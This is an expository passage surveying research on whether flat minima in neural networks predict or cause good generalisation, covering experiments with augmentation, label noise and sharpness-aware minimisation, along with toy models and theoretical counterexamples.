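Batch size is only one of many settings that affect both sharpness and test error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) systematically varied common training settings across more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested over 40 measures that might predict generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as evidence that measures of flatness often outperform those based on weight norms, classification margins or the course of training.

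A measure can predict generalisation well on average and still fail completely in some settings. For example, a measure that ranks pairs of networks correctly 95% of the time in nine experimental settings and never in a tenth still averages 85.5%. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) therefore examined each setting separately, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations of 24 measures derived from the earlier study. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures performed well in 90% of settings on photographs of house numbers, but none did so once CIFAR-10 was included.

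Training choices with little effect on the network can also change a measure substantially. *Position* (2025) scores this fragility for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The parameter count scores 0 because training cannot change it. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness has a median score of 0.49. Adjusting the noise to the size of each weight lowers the score to 0.24, about the same as a measure based on classification margins, at 0.23.

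Changing the optimiser can also break the correlation between flatness and generalisation. The 2021 paper *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* found this when it replaced SGD with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, a variant designed to seek wide regions. In its image-classification experiments, the probability that a randomly initialised network computes the same function as the trained one predicted test error better than flatness did. Flatness predicted test error when it correlated with this probability, and failed when the optimiser changed the local curvature without a matching change in the probability.

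*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling are poor indicators of generalisation in modern networks. The correlation between sharpness and test error was clearly positive in some narrow groups, such as residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one particular combination of data augmentations. It disappeared when all models were compared together, and was much weaker for vision transformers even within a group. Sharpness often correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which can raise or lower test error depending on the task.

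### When groups reverse the correlation

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops or reflections. It gives an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation is positive within every group but negative between groups.

Taleghani and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under each of four augmentation schemes. They measured relative flatness, which, despite its name, is larger at sharper solutions.

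| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Relative flatness | Rank correlation with the gap inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Crops and reflections | 82.1% | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 80.6% | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.73 |

Within each group, sharper networks had larger generalisation gaps. But the networks trained without augmentation were the flattest on average and generalised worst, so anyone choosing between the four schemes by flatness would pick the wrong one.

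In another experiment, Taleghani and colleagues trained 84 networks with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds. Relative flatness had a linear correlation of 0.58 with the generalisation gap and a rank correlation of 0.76. Part of this correlation probably reflects the choice of optimiser, because SGD with momentum gave flatter networks and smaller gaps than AdamW at every learning rate. In the same test on other architectures, the linear correlation was 0.49 for DenseNet-121 and only 0.08 for VGG-16.

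Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, controlled more tightly for chance differences. For each of ten random seeds, they trained networks with the same initial weights and data order, changing only the regularisation. The table shows their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is calculated as test accuracy plus the reported generalisation gap.

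| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Performance was worst in the flattest networks and best in the sharpest. Another measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, also rose with each row down the table, from 0.03 to 5.6.

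Some of this difference may reflect the networks' confidence rather than geometry. Relative flatness contains a factor p(1 − p) for each predicted probability p. Lowering a prediction from 99.99% to 90% multiplies this factor by 900, more than enough to produce the 84-fold increase that came with augmentation. The augmented networks had not fitted every original training image, and the best of them was much less overconfident on test data. The comparison between networks trained without regularisation and with SAM is cleaner because both reached 100% training accuracy, although their confidence on the training images may still have differed.

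The result also depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43, so the flatter network was better there. Augmentation raised the norm to 26 but test accuracy to only 50.8%.

### Wrong labels and more correct labels

Adding training examples usually leads a network to a sharper solution, whether the new labels are right or wrong. Fan and colleagues compared the two cases by measuring the volume of the low-loss region around each solution.

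In one experiment, networks were trained on different amounts of MNIST and then compared on the loss landscape of the smallest training set, which had 60 digits. The network trained on only those 60 digits occupied the largest low-loss region, but its test accuracy was about 67.5%. The network trained on all 60,000 digits reached 97.7%. It also fitted the original 60, but its low-loss region was much smaller. At every tolerance tested, random perturbations could move its weights less far before the loss exceeded the tolerance. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

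This is a counterexample to the flat minima hypothesis, because both networks fit the 60 digits and the sharper one generalises far better. However, someone with only those 60 digits could not use this result to find the better network. Adding mislabelled examples also shrank the regions, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 an extra 3% of wrong labels was enough to shrink them noticeably. The same amount of correctly labelled data shrank them less. Fan and colleagues conclude that most sharp solutions generalise badly and a few generalise very well.

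When the training data stayed fixed, smaller batches led to larger regions and higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. The pattern for larger datasets also had exceptions. In modular addition and in a task with two interlocking spirals, training sometimes ended in a smaller region than those around solutions trained on more data.

Mason-Williams and colleagues separated the effect of sharpness from that of wrong labels in a simpler task, distinguishing points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. Randomising more of the labels produced sharper networks with lower test accuracy. Moving the two circles closer together also produced sharper networks, but these still classified every test point correctly. A narrow gap between the classes forces the network to place its decision boundary precisely, so small changes to the weights raise the loss more.

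### Why the sign changes

The model f(x) = abx can reproduce all these patterns. Suppose the inputs have variance 1, the true slope is s, and the network has learned the slope c with weights of equal magnitude. The Hessian trace is then 2|c|, and the excess test loss is ½(c − s)². Sharpness therefore increases with the steepness of the learned function, however close its slope is to the true one.

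In the table, "more data" means n noiseless examples with a fixed penalty of 5(a² + b²) added to their total loss. The best slope is then s − 10/n.

| What differs between the networks | True slope | Learned slopes | Hessian trace | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of label noise | 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.5 |
| More data: n = 10, 20, 100 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.9 | 2, 3, 3.8 | 0.5, 0.125, 0.005 |
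| Task, learned perfectly | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 0 |

Label noise adds spurious slope, so sharper networks do worse, whereas the slope added by more data is real and sharper networks do better. Changing the task changes sharpness without affecting test error, as it did when the two circles moved closer together.

The same reasoning explains many of the results from larger networks. Correctly labelled data and sensible augmentation help a network learn real distinctions, while wrong labels force it to learn distinctions that do not exist. In the experiment by Taleghani and colleagues, wrong labels raised sharpness and strengthened its correlation with the generalisation gap. Changing the batch size or optimiser gives the network no new information about the task, so much of the remaining variation in sharpness may come from accidental details of the fit.

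What the studies varied does not fully explain why their results differ. Taleghani and colleagues varied the same kinds of settings for VGG-16 as for ResNet-18, but found almost no correlation between flatness and generalisation for VGG-16. By the Fisher–Rao norm, SAM made networks sharper on CIFAR-10 and flatter on TinyImageNet, yet it improved test accuracy on both. In these cases, the architecture, the dataset or the measure must also matter.

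### Flat solutions that memorise

Experiments show only what happens in the networks that people train. In 2023, Wen and colleagues gave a mathematical counterexample to the claim that flatness guarantees good generalisation, using networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two numbers in the list.

A short calculation shows how a flat network can fail on this task. Consider a network that fits every example exactly, with no bias on its output. Suppose a neuron with outgoing weight v has activation h on some example. It contributes h² + v²(d + 1) to the squared gradient of the output, where d + 1 is the squared length of the input plus 1 for the bias. This contribution is at least 2√(d + 1)·|v|h, by the same inequality that gave a minimum trace of 2|c| for the model abx. The products vh must add up to the label,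 which is +1 or −1, so the Hessian trace of any exact fit is at least

2√(d + 1)

A network that memorises the data can reach this minimum. It gives each training input xᵢ its own neuron, with incoming weights t·xᵢ and bias −t(d − 1), for some positive t. The neuron's input is t on xᵢ and at most −t on any other list, because the inner product of two different lists is at most d − 2. So exactly one neuron is active on each training example. Setting t = (d + 1)^(1/4) and the outgoing weight to yᵢ/t gives the smallest possible trace, so no exact fit is flatter. However, the network outputs zero on every input outside the training set.

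Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) proved in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that a flat solution can generalise poorly even when the loss is smooth and convex, and so has no bad local minima. Their strict definition of flatness requires the training loss to be exactly zero throughout a ball around the solution. They constructed a problem in which one such flat solution has a test loss that does not shrink with more training examples, while a sharp solution generalises as well as possible.

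A simpler example shows the idea. Let each example z be a list of d random zeros and ones, and let the loss be

½ Σᵢ zᵢ · max(0, wᵢ − 1)²

If d is much larger than 2ⁿ, some coordinate k is very likely to be zero in all n training examples. Setting w_k = 2 and every other weight to zero gives a solution with zero training loss throughout a ball of radius 1, partly because the training data contain no information about coordinate k. But half of all new examples have z_k = 1, so the expected test loss is ¼. If instead the first weight is 1 and the rest are zero, the loss is zero on every possible example. This solution is nevertheless sharp if z₁ = 1 somewhere in the training set, because the training loss rises as soon as w₁ increases.

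### When the flattest fits do generalise

*Flatness and Generalization* objects that these counterexamples use specially chosen discrete inputs and, in the convex case, handcrafted loss functions. It instead studies d-dimensional Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions in the input space (a *multi-index model*). The network has one hidden layer, no biases, and at least as many neurons as there are examples. The paper measures sharpness as the smallest Hessian trace that can be reached by rescaling the neurons.

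The first theorem concerns bad fits whose incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. In a ReLU network with n examples, their smallest trace is at least about √n times the lowest trace possible. Rescaling therefore cannot make these networks look as flat as the best ones, although it can make a good network look sharp.

The second theorem shows that the flattest fits have a test loss that shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, if the network can represent the true function almost exactly and the label noise has a standard deviation below about 1/√(mn), where m is the number of neurons. For 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, that limit is about 0.0006, compared with a signal of size about 1. More noise makes all the exact fits sharp, so flatness no longer distinguishes good fits from bad ones.

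The experiments used the same numbers of examples and neurons, with 100 input coordinates. Flatness was associated with low test error when the labels depended on a sum of five directions. When they depended on a single direction, the association held for leaky ReLU and quadratic neurons but not for ordinary ReLU neurons. It also did not hold for a target that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate well.

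The counterexample with memorising neurons also works for Gaussian inputs when n = d, the case covered by the theory. In d dimensions, d such points are almost surely linearly independent, so for each training point we can choose incoming weights, without a bias, that give a neuron positive input at that point and negative input at all the others. The same inequality shows that this memorising network has the smallest trace of any exact fit. If the labels are never negative, its average prediction on new inputs is at least about 0.4√d times the average label, which makes it at least about four times too high when d = 100.

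This does not contradict the theorems, because they hold with high probability for a single choice of weights, whereas the memorising weights depend on the sample. *Flatness and Generalization* leaves extending the result to all the flattest fits at once to future work, but the memorising network is a counterexample to that extension for ReLU networks with n = d. The theorems therefore show that flatness can help to exclude some bad fits, but not that the flattest fit will generalise.

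### Does making a network flatter help?

Even a correlation that always had the same sign would not show that flatness causes good generalisation. Changing the flatness and measuring test error is a more direct test, but the result depends on how one changes the flatness. Rescaling the weights can change it without affecting test error. Any method that does affect test error must change the function the network computes, so a change in test error may be due to something other than flatness.

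Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the most common way to seek flat solutions. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, it found larger low-loss regions than ordinary training and gave slightly better accuracy. On MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 training images and from 97.7% to 97.8% with 60,000. Training on 60,000 images instead of 60 improved accuracy by about 30 points, even though the networks trained on more data were sharper on the small dataset.

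SAM gave much larger gains in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, but the networks became sharper by several measures. SAM lowers the loss at one nearby point, which need not reduce curvature in every direction or under every definition of distance. SAM's success is therefore weak evidence that flatness causes better generalisation. Han and colleagues also note that directly encouraging low relative flatness brings no substantial improvement.

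In convex problems, seeking flat minima can worsen generalisation. Schliserman and colleagues studied an idealised version of SAM that finds the exact worst perturbation at each step. It reaches a flat minimum quickly, but for some problems its test loss stays above a positive constant. Ordinary SAM can also end with a high test loss, and in some problems it reaches a sharp minimum. Under the same assumptions, plain gradient descent and SGD generalise at the best possible rate. These are worst-case results and do not imply that SAM usually harms neural networks.

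Using flatness to decide when to stop training has not yet had a clear test. Taleghani and colleagues compared stopping when the validation loss levelled off with stopping when their flatness measure did. The validation-loss rule stopped training after 40 epochs on average, with 79.7% test accuracy. The flatness rule never triggered within the 100-epoch limit, so those networks trained for all 100. They reached 81.6% and were flatter, but the extra training could explain both differences.

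### Does making a network sharper hurt?

Han and colleagues trained networks to reduce the usual loss minus a multiple of relative flatness, which rewards sharp solutions. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached a final validation accuracy of about 60%, compared with 78% for the best ordinary training. A vision transformer trained this way on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, reached about 38%, compared with 43%.

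In other runs, Han and colleagues removed the reward for sharpness partway through. On CIFAR-10, relative flatness fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training, and accuracy returned to normal. The transformer also recovered, as its relative flatness fell from 22,213 to 313. They describe this as artificially induced grokking.

For comparison, the same study added a loss term that prevents *neural collapse*, the tendency of a network to map all training examples of a class to nearly the same point in its last hidden layer. This left both test accuracy and relative flatness unchanged, so the damage from rewarding sharpness is not simply the effect of adding any unusual term to the loss.

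The experiment still does not isolate flatness. A network can increase relative flatness by staying uncertain, which conflicts with fitting the labels. Han and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and report that it makes training in sharp regions difficult. They also used standard regularisation to help the networks recover after removing the reward. The lower accuracy could therefore come from uncertain predictions or disrupted learning rather than from sharpness. And 60% accuracy on ten classes is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the results support the claim that networks need flatness to reach the best accuracy, but not that they need it to generalise at all.

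Results on grokking also depend on the measure. Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and saw relative flatness, which is lower for flatter minima, fall sharply near the point where validation accuracy began to rise. This suggests that generalising solutions are flatter. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition and saw the volume of the low-loss region shrink steadily as test accuracy rose, which suggests that generalising solutions are sharper.

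Both findings can be correct, because relative flatness describes only the last layer and falls as predictions become more confident, while the volume depends on all the weights. The networks and training methods also differed. No one has yet compared the two measures on the same training run, so the modular arithmetic experiments do not yet settle whether grokking networks move to flatter regions.

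Direct tests on language models are few and small. Han and colleagues fine-tuned TinyBERT and DistilGPT2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews into five grades. Rewarding sharpness again delayed generalisation, and accuracy recovered after they removed the reward. Mason-Williams and colleagues also report experiments on language data in which regularisation made the best models sharper. The two results disagree in the same way as those from image classifiers. Han and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to large language models.
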